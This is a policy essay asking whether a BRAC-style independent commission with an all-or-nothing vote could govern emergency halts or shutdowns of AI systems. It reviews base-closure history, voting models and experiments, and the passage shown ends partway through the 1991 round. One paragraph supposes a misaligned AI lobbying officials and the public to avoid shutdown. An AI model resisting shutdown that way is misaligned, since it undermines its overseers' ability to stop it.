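# Would a Base-Closure Commission Work for AI Emergencies?

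## How base closure worked, and what counts as an AI emergency measure

The United States used a procedure called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) to close or shrink military bases in five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. An independent commission settled on a list of bases, which took effect unless the President or Congress rejected the whole list. Congress adopted the procedure after a decade in which almost no bases had closed through ordinary politics, and politicians have proposed copying it for other painful decisions ever since. Emergency action against a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system is a possible candidate, because a government might have to impose heavy losses on powerful companies quickly, while experts still dispute the danger.

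Until the 1970s the Secretary of Defense closed bases largely on his own authority. Plans that Robert McNamara announced in 1961 led to more than 700 closures in three years, according to *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010), and members of Congress whose districts lost bases had no formal way to intervene. They gained one through restrictions that became permanent in 1977, which required the Defense Department to tell Congress as soon as a base became a candidate for closure and then prepare an environmental impact statement. Richard Armey, the congressman who later proposed the commission, complained that one statement could take two years and cost over $1 million, after which any well-organized group could ask a court to order another. According to Brito, the department closed no major bases between 1977 and 1988.

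### The steps of the 1990 Act

The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990 governed every round of base closures after the first. The *Base Closure Statute*, the Act's text as amended for 2005, sets out a fixed order of steps.

The Secretary of Defense began with a force-structure plan, which estimated the threats the country would face over six years (twenty for the 2005 round), the military units it would need, and the money it would have. The plan could not refer, even indirectly, to any domestic base that might close. Before naming any bases, the Secretary also published the criteria for choosing them, took public comments for at least 30 days, and gave Congress a short period to disapprove the criteria. For 2005, Congress wrote the criteria into the law itself, again before the list of bases came out. Four criteria concerned military value and had priority, and the other four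 covered costs and savings, the local economy, the capacity of communities to support the forces, and the environment.

The Secretary published a list only after this, with a justification for each closure or realignment (moving and cutting a base's work without shutting the base). He had to consider all domestic bases equally, whether or not the department had tried to close them before. Officials who supplied information had to certify that it was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the list and how the department had made it.

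The list next went to the commission, which had eight members in the 1990s and nine in 2005. The President nominated them, subject to Senate confirmation. The Act recommended but did not require that he consult the leaders of both parties in Congress on six of the seats. Other rules limited the Defense Department's influence. No more than a third of the staff, and no more than a fifth of the professional analysts, could be on loan from the department, and nobody who had recently worked on its recommendations could join the staff. The commission held public hearings, and from late 1993 witnesses testified under oath.

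The commission could change the Secretary's list only if it found that he had "deviated substantially" from the force plan and the criteria. That finding was enough to remove a base, but to add one the commission also had to publish a notice 45 days before it reported and hold hearings on the change. In 2005 Congress made it harder still to add a base. Two commissioners had to visit the base, the Secretary had 15 days to explain why he had left it out, and seven of the nine commissioners had to agree.

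The President then approved or disapproved the commission's list. He could object to part of it and give his reasons, but he could not remove a base from it himself. If he objected, the commission sent him a revised list, and the round ended if he did not approve all of it by the deadline.

After the President approved a list, Congress had 45 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The Act fixed the resolution's wording so that it rejected the whole list, and nobody could amend it to spare a particular base. This is an all-or-nothing vote. Davis (2005), in *“Fast Track” Congressional Consideration of Recommendations of the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Commission*, describes how the rules also kept a resolution from stalling. A committee that had not reported a resolution within 20 days lost control of it, any member could then move to bring it to the floor, and each chamber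 could debate it for at most two hours before voting. If no resolution became law, the Secretary had to close every base on the list, starting within two years and finishing within six. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) reports that, according to the Defense Department, all the earlier rounds met the six-year limit.

The 1988 round used a rougher version of the process. Its commission answered to the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, who had appointed its 12 members. Schwalbe's *An Exposé on Base Realignment and Closure Commissions* recounts that the commission chose the bases without a prior Pentagon list and worked mostly behind closed doors. The Secretary, rather than the President, accepted or rejected the whole list, and an accepted list bound the department unless Congress disapproved it. Legislators complained afterwards that they had to file freedom-of-information requests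 to learn how the commission had reached its conclusions, and one said that no commissioner or staff member had visited Fort Dix, the New Jersey base at the centre of the dispute. The 1990 Act addressed those complaints with published criteria, certified data, an audit and open hearings, but kept the all-or-nothing choice.

### What the disapproval default does to the votes

Under a disapproval default, a proposal takes effect unless the legislature passes a resolution against it. Much of the base-closure procedure's force comes from this rule because of the number of votes needed to block a proposal.

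A joint resolution is a form of legislation, so the President can veto it. The House Committee on Armed Services' *Disapproving the Recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (2005) states that to stop a list, both houses had to pass the resolution, and then either the President had to sign it or both houses had to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if every member votes. A President who wanted the closures therefore needed only 146 representatives or 34 senators to vote to sustain his veto.

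An ordinary bill to close the same bases would need 218 representatives, 51 senators and the President's signature, and its supporters would have to hold that coalition together while members traded amendments to save their own bases. The default moved the burden to the bases' defenders. They also faced a likely veto, because the President had just certified in writing that he approved of every closure on the list. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer concluded in *The Limits of Delegation* (1999), an article for the Cato Institute, that Congress had designed its own check to be almost useless once the commission had finished its list.

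The President could end a round by declining to approve the list, and no majority in Congress, however large, could use the procedure to revive it. He could also end a round earlier by not nominating commissioners on time. Closures went ahead if Congress did nothing, but not if the President did nothing, so the default constrained only Congress. The procedure worked when the President wanted closures and Congress was willing to allow them, but it could not force closures on a President who did not want them.

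The deadlines and the ban on amendments were weaker protections than they look. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and Davis points out that this includes rules written into a statute, so either chamber could have set these aside without passing a new law. The House did change the timetable in 1989, agreeing unanimously to postpone its vote on the first list until April 18. The veto was a stronger protection because a chamber cannot waive it. A separate law to rescue one favoured base would have needed the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

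### The calendar of the 2005 round

The last round shows how long the procedure took. The dates below come from the *BRAC 2005 Timeline* (a Defense Department calendar), the Act, and the report of the House Committee on Armed Services.

| Step | Legal deadline | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Congress authorizes a new round | none | December 28, 2001 |
| Secretary of Defense starts the internal review | none | November 15, 2002 |
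| Secretary publishes final criteria | not shown | February 12, 2004 |
| Secretary sends Congress the force plan | with the 2005 budget | March 23, 2004 |
| Secretary makes last revisions to the plan | March 15, 2005 | March 15, 2005 |
| Commissioners take office | nominations by March 15, 2005 | April 1, 2005 |
| Secretary submits his list | May 16, 2005 | May 13, 2005 |
| Commission reports to the President | September 8, 2005 | September 8, 2005 |
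| President approves the list | September 23, 2005 | September 15, 2005 |
| Representative Ray LaHood introduces a disapproval resolution | 10 days after the President's approval | September 20, 2005 |
| House committee recommends rejecting the resolution, 43–14 | 20 days after the President's approval | September 27, 2005 |
| House votes on the resolution | before the 45 days end | October 27, 2005 |
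| Commission closes down | April 15, 2006 | not shown |

President Bush approved the list at once. If he had sent it back, the commission would have had until October 20 to revise it, and he would have had until November 7 to accept the revision. On the day of the House vote, the Bush administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2005) strongly opposed the disapproval resolution. The resolution failed by 85 votes to 324, according to GovTrack's *House Vote 548* (2005). With 409 members voting for or against, it needed 205 votes to pass and would have needed 273 to override a veto, so it failed without one. The 45 days excluded any congressional break of more than three days, and the list was expected to become law in mid-November, according to the Associated Press' *House OKs Next Round of Base Closures* (2005).

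The procedure took 125 days from the Secretary's list to the President's approval, and about six months from the list to the end of Congress's review. More than three years of preparation came before the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) puts the whole round at roughly ten years, from authorization to the last closure.

### Three types of AI emergency measure

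An AI emergency measure is a government act that quickly restricts, suspends or shuts down AI systems, or their development, because of a suspected serious danger. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the most exposed to such measures. The measures come in three types, which differ in whom they affect and how fast they have to work.

The narrowest measure is an order against one model, the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated agent. The government might tell the model's developer to withdraw it, limit who may use it, or switch it off. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was one such measure. Everyone knows from the first day which developer stands to lose. There is also little to package, because legislators have nothing to trade when the list has only one entry.

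A temporary halt is broader, and of the three types of measure it looks most like a list of bases to close. The government stops a whole class of training or deployment for a set period, such as every training run above a certain amount of computing power, or every release of systems that can break into computer networks without human help. Several developers lose at once, but not equally, since a company weeks away from finishing a new model loses more than a rival that has just released one. Each has a reason to ask for a narrower definition or an exemption.

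The third type is a standing duty to be able to shut systems down. The government imposes it before any emergency, and it requires developers or data centre operators to keep the equipment, staff and procedures to stop a system when an official tells them to. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, is an example. Someone must still order the shutdown, and the duty does not settle who may give that order or who may block it.

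The first two types require faster action than anything in the 1990 Act. A model that is copying itself onto outside computers, or helping someone build a weapon, might leave officials only days or hours to act. The base-closure commission dealt with surplus property, which could wait a year. Congress kept urgent closures out of the commission's process, and the *Base Closure Statute* preserved the existing power to close a base for reasons of national security or in a military emergency.

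The argument for using a similar procedure anyway is that an AI and its backers might resist emergency measures. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might try to stay in operation by persuading officials and the public that it is harmless. People with money or careers invested in it might also lobby to keep it running. Either could win over a few members at a time and split a coalition that had agreed on the danger in general. An insulated procedure, which limits in advance how far politicians and lobbies can alter a particular decision, would give them fewer chances to change the outcome.

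Whether the base-closure version would do that job depends on scope conditions as well as rules. A scope condition is a fact about the situation that must hold for a procedure to work as it did elsewhere. Legislators can write a commission, a deadline or a ban on amendments into any bill, but they cannot write in a scope condition. Dorothy Robyn, who oversaw military bases in the Obama administration, identified two such conditions, though she did not use the term. Robyn (2023), in *Speaker McCarthy*, was responding to a proposal to cut federal spending through a BRAC-style commission. She argued that the original worked because everyone involved agreed that closing some bases would benefit the country, and because local politics was the only obstacle to closing any particular one. Neither condition held for the federal budget, where the parties disagreed about whether to cut at all, and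 she thought Congress was very unlikely even to authorize the procedure there.

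## Theory: which problem an all-or-nothing vote solves

Robyn's two conditions describe a legislature whose members want a result but are unwilling to vote for it. Political scientists call this a collective dilemma, in which members who each act sensibly for themselves together produce a result they all think is worse. Kenneth Mayer used the idea in *Closing Military Bases (Finally)* (1995) to explain why Congress gave the base-closure commission so much power, and he returned to it in his 1999 article.

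According to Mayer, most members of Congress had accepted by the late 1980s that some bases had to close, as long as they were in someone else's district. A closure saved each taxpayer almost nothing, but the town around the base expected to lose jobs and would blame its representative at the next election, so members defended local bases that they would have called wasteful anywhere else. Mayer's oddest example is the Naval Academy's dairy farm, which dated from 1911, when contaminated milk had given midshipmen typhoid. By the 1960s, commercial dairies could supply the milk for less. The Navy announced in 1965 that it would close the farm, but Congress passed a law forbidding it. The ban lasted until 1998, even though the Navy had calculated that buying milk would save $260,000 a year.

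### The dilemma in numbers

In this invented example, a country has 100 districts with one base each and needs to close 20 bases. Each closure costs its own district 10 and saves 20, which all 100 districts share equally. Closing 20 bases saves 400, or 4 per district. The 80 districts that keep their bases each gain 4, and the 20 that lose one each have a net loss of 6.

Suppose members vote on one base at a time. A single closure is worth 0.2 to each district, and the district with the base loses 9.8 after counting its own 0.2. Its member should lose the vote 99 to 1. But he can promise to help a colleague keep a base in return for the colleague's vote. The colleague gives up only 0.2 by voting to spare the member's base, so he gains from the trade if the promise cuts the risk of losing his own base by more than about two percentage points. With one base in five due to close, nearly everyone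 has a reason to make such trades. If enough members do, no base closes and no district gains anything.

This kind of vote trading is called logrolling, and *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) describes a case of it. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee proposed closing the Staten Island naval base. Many people had long thought the base superfluous, and several New York Democrats opposed it. Susan Molinari, a first-term Republican from New York, warned colleagues that their own bases could be next. She lined up Republicans and other members whose bases were in danger, and passed a substitute amendment that saved the Staten Island base.

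Now suppose the 100 members vote on a procedure before anyone has drawn up a list. Each has a 20% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 2, and is certain to gain 4 from the savings. Every member therefore expects a net gain of 2, so all 100 accept. Once the list comes out, 20 of them regret it, but they now find it much harder to trade for their colleagues' votes. A colleague who helps one of them must reject the whole list and give up 4, compared with 0.2 before. Twight's (1989) *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* attributes the power of the 1988 law to this change, which made members weigh the entire package instead of one base at a time.

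### Why Congress chose an independent commission

A legislature in this position has alternatives to a commission. Epstein and O'Halloran describe three choices Congress had in the late 1980s: leave every base open, pass a law naming the ones to close, or delegate the decision. Leaving every base open had become expensive, since the Cold War was easing, the budget was tight and closures were expected to save between $2 billion and $5 billion a year. A law naming bases would have invited logrolling, and members also feared that party and committee leaders would protect their own districts.

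That left delegation, but the Democrats, who held the majority, did not trust the Pentagon to choose. They remembered the closures after the Vietnam War, which had fallen mostly on Democratic districts. They were still suspicious after the 1988 round, and when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed his own list in 1990, more than 99% of the lost jobs were in Democratic districts, by Epstein and O'Halloran's count. An independent commission was unpredictable, but it was fair "ex ante", meaning before anyone knew the result. Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that Congress chose it mainly to get good policy, because it could have set up such a commission at any time in the previous twelve years. They think members compared the political harm they would suffer from each way of deciding and picked the least harmful.

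Mayer describes the same choice using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing how the rules will affect them. Behind the veil, members can agree on the common good and leave an agent to divide the losses and take the blame. Mayer adds that this works only if Congress gives up the power to revise the agent's decisions. If Congress keeps that power, it is again responsible for the outcome and faces the same dilemma.

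In practice, the veil hid less from members than the theory assumes. Representative Herbert Bateman of Virginia knew that Fort Monroe, a base in his district, was at risk. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, he got a rule into the 1988 law that any closure had to pay for itself within six years. Clearing the fort's unexploded Confederate shells would have cancelled the savings for at least 25 years, so it stayed open. Brito notes that other members with likely closures in their districts fought the bill, and that the veil may have hidden more from voters than from members. A member could vote for savings in general without voting to close the base at home. Senator Phil Gramm told a hearing in 1985 that under such a scheme he could lie down in front of the bulldozers, have an aide drag him away at the last moment, and go home a hero.

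If Brito is right, members accepted the procedure partly because it protected them from blame, and not only, as in the simple model, because they didn't know which bases would close. That makes the procedure somewhat sturdier, since a member who suspects he will lose a base may still accept it. But his voters must believe that the decision was out of his hands and that the people who made it were fair. Mayer's 1995 article emphasizes both points. Congress gave members a way to show concern for the affected towns, and it took care that the public would accept the commission's decision as legitimate.

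Congress also kept the commission's task small. McCubbins writes in *Abdication or Delegation?* that lawmakers have relied on executive officials to fill in the details of legislation since the beginning of the Republic, and Mayer reports McCubbins's view that lawmakers give an agent less power the broader its responsibility. A commission that can only compare military bases cannot do much unexpected harm. Mayer contrasts this with a body that must weigh mass-transit subsidies against student aid or a military pay raise. Officials can say which of two air bases is less cost-effective, but no common measure ranks such different programs, and Congress has been unwilling to let outsiders make that kind of choice by default.

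### Who pays, who gains, and who knows it

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether people see the costs and the benefits as falling on a few or on many. When a few gain and many bear the costs, as with a subsidy to one industry, the policy passes easily because the many hardly notice the costs. When both are widespread, ordinary majorities decide, and when both are narrow, rival interest groups compete. Base closure is the fourth type, in which a few lose and many gain. Such measures are hard to pass because the losers organize while the winners have little reason to.

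Wilson's scheme depends on the costs and benefits people perceive. An AI emergency measure therefore belongs in the same category only if people believe it would make the whole public safer while imposing heavy costs on a few companies. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sees costs and no benefits, and hiding the names of the losers gives him no reason to want the measure.

Wilson's scheme also puts all narrow losers in one category, whereas Robyn's second condition, that only local politics stood in the way, separates local losers from groups that span many districts. Base closures met this condition because no wider division in Congress remained to block them once the procedure had dealt with local politics. Spending cuts often fail it because they threaten agencies' missions and the interests of groups across many districts. Robyn puts climate policy and immigration reform in the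 same class as spending cuts.

Not knowing who will lose can also lead people to reject a good measure. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, imagine an economy in which 60% of people work in an industry that a reform would shrink and 40% in one that it would expand. The reform would give 0.2 each to the 40% already in the expanding industry and to the 20% who would move there from the shrinking one. The remaining 40% would lose 0.2 each. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would win by 60 to 40. But nobody in the shrinking industry knows whether they will manage the move. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067, so they all rationally vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40.

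The same uncertainty can also lead people to pass a reform that most of them then regret. In another of their examples, 90% of people work in the shrinking industry. A minority of these workers would gain 0.3 each and the majority would lose 0.067. Each worker expects a small gain of 0.015, so everyone votes yes, and 70% of the population ends up worse off. The losers now know who they are and can vote for repeal. Voters have no similar reason to reconsider a reform they rejected, because nobody learns how it would have turned out. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of businesses that later became the reform's firmest defenders.

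A later comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to argue that a reform may last longer than this suggests, because people move into the activities that benefit and then vote to keep it. But moving takes time, and a halt of a few months would give few people a reason to change their line of work.

In the base example, not knowing who will lose helps because the average member gains and 80 of the 100 are still ahead once they know the list. Condition 4, that nobody should know the losers when Congress adopts the procedure, is therefore useful only when other conditions also hold. A member who knows nothing about his own position must expect to gain from the measure, and those who turn out to lose must be too few to undo it.

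### A laboratory test of delegation

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon tested whether handing a decision to one person helps a group do what is good for all its members. They put 216 participants, mostly students, into groups of nine. In each period, everyone received 100 tokens to keep or contribute to a common account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.35 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.15 to the person who gave it. Each person ended with 135 tokens if all nine contributed everything, and 100 if nobody contributed. Someone who contributed nothing while the other eight contributed everything ended with 220.

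All the groups played five periods in which each member chose his own contribution. Average contributions started at about 45% and fell to about 15%. Some groups continued this way and were contributing about 1% by period 20. Other groups elected one member each period to set everyone's contribution, including his own, with no appeal. Average contributions in these groups stayed above 85%, whether or not members could send each other messages beforehand. In groups that had messages but no elections, the messages raised contributions at first, but contributions fell to about 13% by period 20.

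The elected deciders could have made the others pay while keeping their own tokens, but they did so in only 7% of decisions. In about 73%, they made everyone pay in full. Voters re-elected 93% of deciders who had made everyone pay, but only 30% of those who had exempted themselves. In one group, the decider organized a majority of five who paid nothing and benefited from the other four members' payments for several periods.

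A second experiment let people choose whether to put themselves under an elected decider. Those who stayed out still got their share of the common account, so each person had a selfish reason to stay out while the others joined. When participants couldn't send each other messages, hardly anyone joined, and groups contributed 11% of their tokens. When they could, groups contributed 60%, and three of the six groups contributed all their tokens in most periods. The successful groups often agreed that the decider would take everything if all nine members joined and nothing if anyone stayed out.

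These results support the idea that delegation can resolve a collective dilemma, and they suggest that groups find it harder to adopt delegation than to operate under it. They provide little evidence about cases where people dispute the danger, because every participant knew that the account would grow by 35%. Nobody had to vote on a package, no outside company lobbied the decider, and each participant had the same amount at stake. The deciders also faced re-election every period, whereas a base-closure commission reported and then dissolved.

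### The seven conditions

These texts and the rules of the 1990 Act yield seven conditions under which a base-closure procedure should work. Some have more support than others.

| Condition | Main support | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement that losses must be imposed | Robyn; Mayer | Members can still differ over the size of the gain |
| 2. A President and a Congress that both want the result | The veto rules of the 1990 Act; Robyn | It follows from the law more than from any theory |
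| 3. Local, bearable costs and widely spread benefits | Robyn; Mayer; Wilson | Losers who can organize nationally do not fit |
| 4. Losers unknown when the procedure is adopted | Mayer; Epstein and O'Halloran | Fernandez and Rodrik; some members guessed in advance |
| 5. A narrow choice on a common measure | Mayer; McCubbins, as Mayer reports him | Members can shape the measure, as at Fort Monroe |
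| 6. Staff and data that both sides trust | Mayer; Epstein and O'Halloran; Twight | Trust can fail between rounds |
| 7. Enough time | The calendar of the 1990 Act | Brito: speed held lobbyists back |

The most widely supported condition is agreement that someone must lose. Robyn makes it her first requirement, and Mayer says the only question about base closure was which bases to close. A willing President is needed mainly because the law let him end a round by declining to approve the list. Robyn's requirement also covers him, because she calls for agreement from all the players.

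Losses have to be bearable as well as local. Mayer thinks members gave up their power over the list only as long as they could politically survive a closure at home. Congress helped by spreading the closures over four rounds, with three of the four lists announced outside election years. Several studies found that towns suffered less than they had feared and often did better in the long run. Robyn's second requirement is also relevant, because a loss that stays local does not set one party or national movement against another.

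Trust in the staff and data mattered because members of Congress suspected the Pentagon of using closures to punish opponents. The 1988 law barred the commission from drawing more than half of its staff from recent Defense Department employees. Trust was easy to lose, as Congress found in the 1995 dispute over two air bases.

Time has the weakest theoretical support. None of these authors argues that a slow procedure is better in itself, and Brito reports a reason to think a fast one is better. The 1988 commission had less than three months between the signing of the law and its deadline, which gave towns and lobbyists little chance to organize. Later rounds gave them much longer. The case for time is indirect, because officials need it to collect data on a common measure, have auditors check the data, and hold hearings that make the result legitimate. The 1988 commission had started work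 in May, five months before the law passed. In a procedure for emergencies, officials would have to do most of that work before the emergency.

### The same example with an AI halt

Suppose the same 100 districts face a temporary halt to AI training instead of a list of bases. The numbers are again invented. Under the halt, 20 districts would lose 10 each, because they have the companies and data centres, and the other 80 would lose 1 each. The total loss is 280, so a member who does not know which group his district is in would expect it to lose 2.8. The halt averts a loss of 40 in every district if the threat is real, and nothing if it is not.

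A member who does not know whether he will be among the losers supports the procedure only if he puts the threat above 7%, the point at which 40 times his estimate exceeds 2.8. Suppose 55 members put the threat at 20% and the other 45 put it at 1%. Each of the 55 expects to gain 5.2 from the halt, while each of the 45 expects to lose 2.4, even before any company is named. Hiding who will lose therefore unites only members whose estimates are on the same side of 7%.

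Base closure could work even if members disagreed substantially about its benefits. In the example, a member who thought the savings were only half as large would still have broken even. Here the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and the groups disagree about whether there is any benefit to share. The 55 could still pass the procedure as an ordinary law over the objections of the 45, if the President signed it. But they would be using a majority they already had, and a later Congress with different estimates could repeal the law.

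Secrecy about the losers does change some votes. When members know where they stand, those from the 20 hard-hit districts want a halt only if they put the threat above 25%, and those from the other 80 want one if they put it above 2.5%. When the losers are hidden, the threshold is 7% for everyone. A member from a hard-hit district who puts the threat at 15% now supports the halt. A member from one of the other districts who puts it at 5% now opposes it, because he would accept a cost of 1 but won't risk losing 10. If everyone's estimate were 5%, all 100 would reject the procedure beforehand, yet 80 would vote for the halt once they knew their own costs. This is close to the reversal that Fernandez and Rodrik describe, although at 5% the halt would cost the country more than it was worth.

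### Agreeing on a judge instead

A good objection to this argument is that members who disagree about a threat may still agree in advance on who should judge it, just as people who expect opposite verdicts can accept the same judge. Perhaps a commission could therefore decide both whether an AI system is dangerous and what to do about it.

In the example, the objection is correct if the judge never errs. A perfect judge orders the halt only when the threat is real, and then every district gains 40 for an expected cost of 2.8. The member who puts the threat at 1% expects a gain of about 0.4, because he thinks the halt will almost never come. The member who puts it at 20% expects 7.4, which is more than the 5.2 he would expect from an immediate halt. Everyone therefore accepts without having to change his mind about the threat.

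The two members disagree again if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose he recognizes 90% of real threats but sometimes orders a halt when there is no danger. The doubter, who sees a 1% chance of danger, accepts him only if he raises a false alarm in fewer than about 12% of the cases where there is none. The member who sees a 20% chance would accept him however often he raised false alarms. But if that member could get a halt without the judge, he would accept only a judge who caught at least 70% of real threats. The two can agree on a judge only if they have similar views of how often he will miss real threats and how often he will raise false alarms. A long record of past decisions would help them form those views, but the record is short for a new kind of danger, and a doubter may well distrust any expert who already sounds worried.

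The base-closure law gives some encouragement, because members of Congress did agree on the judge in advance. Twight recounts that Defense Secretary Carlucci appointed the first nine commissioners in the spring of 1988, months before Congress voted on the law that gave them their power, partly so that members could see that the commissioners were competent and not partisan. Brito reports that Carlucci also persuaded two former members of Congress, the Republican Jack Edwards and the Democrat Abraham Ribicoff, to share the chair. But most members had already accepted that some bases should close, so they needed the commission to decide which ones, not whether the country had a problem.

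A group also has to agree on who decides, and it may fail because each member has his own reasons to hold out. In the second experiment by Hamman and colleagues, half of the groups failed to sustain full contributions even when they could talk, although participants agreed on the value of the common account and could dismiss a bad decider after one period.

A narrower task would make agreement easier, consistent with the rule Mayer takes from McCubbins. Congress could ask the judge to decide only whether a particular event had happened, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers without permission, and give him no discretion over how worried to be about AI in general. A doubter who thinks the event very unlikely would expect such a rule to do him little harm. Congress would still have to agree in advance that the event was serious enough to justify a halt, and it would need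 people with the access and skill to confirm that the event had happened.

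## What the base-closing rounds show

Twight notes that the Defense Department recommended hundreds of closures and realignments during the deadlock of 1977 to 1988. Members of Congress opposed them to protect local jobs, but they also distrusted, with reason, the officials who picked the bases.

### Closures as political punishment

*Bureaucratic Politics and the Defense Budget* (Richardson, 1995) retells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson warned the Texas delegation that he would close Amarillo Air Force Base if its members did not vote to extend the limit on the national debt. They refused, and he closed it. *Congress Slices Some Pork* (Gallis, 1991) reports that President Nixon's closures fell overwhelmingly on Democratic districts and states. Newport, Rhode Island, stopped being a home port for the Atlantic fleet in 1973, and the state's unemployment rate rose from 6% to 18% within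 a year. Massachusetts, the only state to vote against Nixon in 1972, lost several bases in 1973. Sam Rayburn, a long-serving Speaker of the House, reportedly advised new members not to seek bases, because a base left its member at the department's mercy.

Rayburn's advice comes from Mayer, who gives two later examples. In 1986 Congress asked the Defense Department to suggest budget cuts, and Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, all in the districts of prominent Democrats: Speaker Tip O'Neill, Pat Schroeder and William Gray III. Dick Cheney's list of January 1990 had 55 closures and realignments, and the job losses fell almost entirely on Democratic districts. According to the Congressional Research Service's history of the first four rounds, Cheney drew up the list without a commission because the department regarded closing bases as the executive branch's business.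 Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the list and said only a new commission could produce a fair one. Congress created that commission in November.

According to the same history, most people involved already accepted that many of the country's roughly 3,800 bases could be closed, but they disagreed about which ones.

### How agreement came about

That acceptance was recent, and budget pressure had a lot to do with it. Defense funding rose by 53% in real terms between 1980 and 1985, Richardson reports, but the forces hardly grew. The Navy went from 13 aircraft carriers to 14, and the Air Force from 37 fighter wings to 38. Growing deficits, the stock market crash of October 1987 and a series of scandals over weapons contracts then turned Congress against further increases. The defense budget fell by about 11% in real terms between 1986 and 1989,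 and closing surplus bases was an obvious way to save money.

Some bases were very hard to justify keeping open. Mayer describes Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City, which the Army set up in 1862 to guard telegraph and stagecoach routes and to watch the Mormon settlers. By the 1980s it had shrunk to 1% of its original size, much of it in the middle of a university campus, and people knew it mainly for its comfortable surroundings and nearby ski resorts. Utah's members of Congress had stopped the Carter administration from closing it, but the 1988 commission finally closed it.

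Richard Armey's first attempt to set up a commission failed by seven votes in the House in 1987. A year later the Democratic leaders saw that his idea had bipartisan support and took charge of it. Aspin and Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, attached it to the annual defense bill and struck out most of the amendments that three other House committee chairmen had added to protect particular interests. Richardson concludes that the law came out of a budget bargain rather than a considered plan for the armed forces. If he is right, the agreement behind the first of the seven conditions depended partly on tight budgets and could weaken when budgets loosened.

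The House passed the base-closure legislation by only 223 votes to 186 (Hadwiger 1991, *Pork and Votes*). Not all of the 186 wanted to keep every base. According to the Congressional Research Service, some opponents thought bases could close without a new law, and others thought Congress was abdicating its responsibilities.

Hadwiger's figures also allow a rough test of condition 4, that the losers should be unknown when Congress adopts the procedure. Members whose districts later turned out to be among the hardest hit had voted 12 to 10 in favor of the procedure, or 55%, the same share as in the House as a whole. Once the list was out, they voted 15 to 9 to reject it, while the full House voted 381 to 43 to let it stand. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the theory that members are more likely to oppose the process once they know their districts will lose.

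### Five lists

The next table shows the five rounds. The savings are the annual amounts officials expected from each round once the closures were complete, except for 2005, where the figure is an estimate made afterwards.

| Round | Closures | House vote to reject the list (for–against) | Yearly savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 86 | 43–381 | $0.7 billion |
| 1991 | 34 | 60–364 | $1.5 billion |
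| 1993 | 130 | no resolution became law | $2.3 billion |
| 1995 | 79 | 75–343 | $1.6 billion |
| 2005 | 24 major ones, and many smaller | 85–324 | $3.8 billion |

The first four rows combine figures from the Congressional Research Service, Schwalbe, Hadwiger and Mayer. Closure counts vary with the definition of a base. GAO's *Military Bases* (1997) found that the first four rounds closed 97 of the country's 495 major domestic bases, 70 in the first three rounds and 27 in 1995. The Congressional Research Service counts 98 in total and 28 in 1995. For 2005, GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) gives 24 major closures and 24 major realignments, but a speaker in the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record put them at 22 and 33. The sources also differ by two on the number of votes against the 1995 resolution, which the Congressional Research Service gives as 345.

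No list came close to defeat, though the share of the House voting to reject rose with each vote in the table, from 10% to 14%, 18% and 21%. Those votes probably overstate how many members wanted to stop the closures, because a member could please voters at home by opposing a list that was certain to survive. Frank Tejeda of San Antonio, who introduced the 1995 resolution, told the House that he was probably engaged in a "primal scream" and a fruitless protest.

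The savings are less certain than the votes. In 1997 the Defense Department expected the first four rounds to cost $23 billion by 2001 and to save $5.6 billion a year after that, slightly less than the $6.1 billion total in the table's first four rows. GAO agreed that the savings would be substantial but could not confirm the amount, because accounting systems track spending rather than savings and the services rarely updated their savings estimates. The first estimates also left out environmental cleanup, on the grounds that the department would have to pay for it whether or not it closed the bases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department also cut its forecast of revenue from land sales from $4.1 billion to $1.2 billion, mainly because it gave most of the land to other agencies and local governments for free.

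Critics and officials could not agree on what one base cost. In 1994 Business Executives for National Security, a study group, complained that the Navy had reopened Carswell Air Force Base in Texas after the Air Force left. The group said the base cost $197 million a year to maintain, while the department said it cost $15 million.

Later estimates of the savings are still large. According to GAO, by 2005 the department had saved about $29 billion after costs and cut its domestic infrastructure by about 20%. *Base Instincts* (2025), a paper by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns for more closures, puts the yearly savings from all five rounds at $13.8 billion after adjusting for inflation and cleanup costs. Condition 1 therefore held in a limited sense. Members agreed that closures would save money but did not know how much, and the procedure did not require them to know.

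### How the commission earned trust

The 1990 Act's rules on certified data, borrowed staff, audits and open hearings were first tested in 1991, when the Navy failed to document its choices. GAO found that the Army and Air Force had supported their recommendations well, but the Navy's records were inadequate for GAO to judge its bases independently. GAO asked for more records, and Gallis recounts that voluminous files arrived two days before the deadline, too late for a full review. The commission called in the Chief of Naval Operations to explain a claim that the Navy would save $36 million by mothballing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard (keeping it in reserve with a small crew). He said "We didn't use numbers" and admitted that the evaluation had been subjective.

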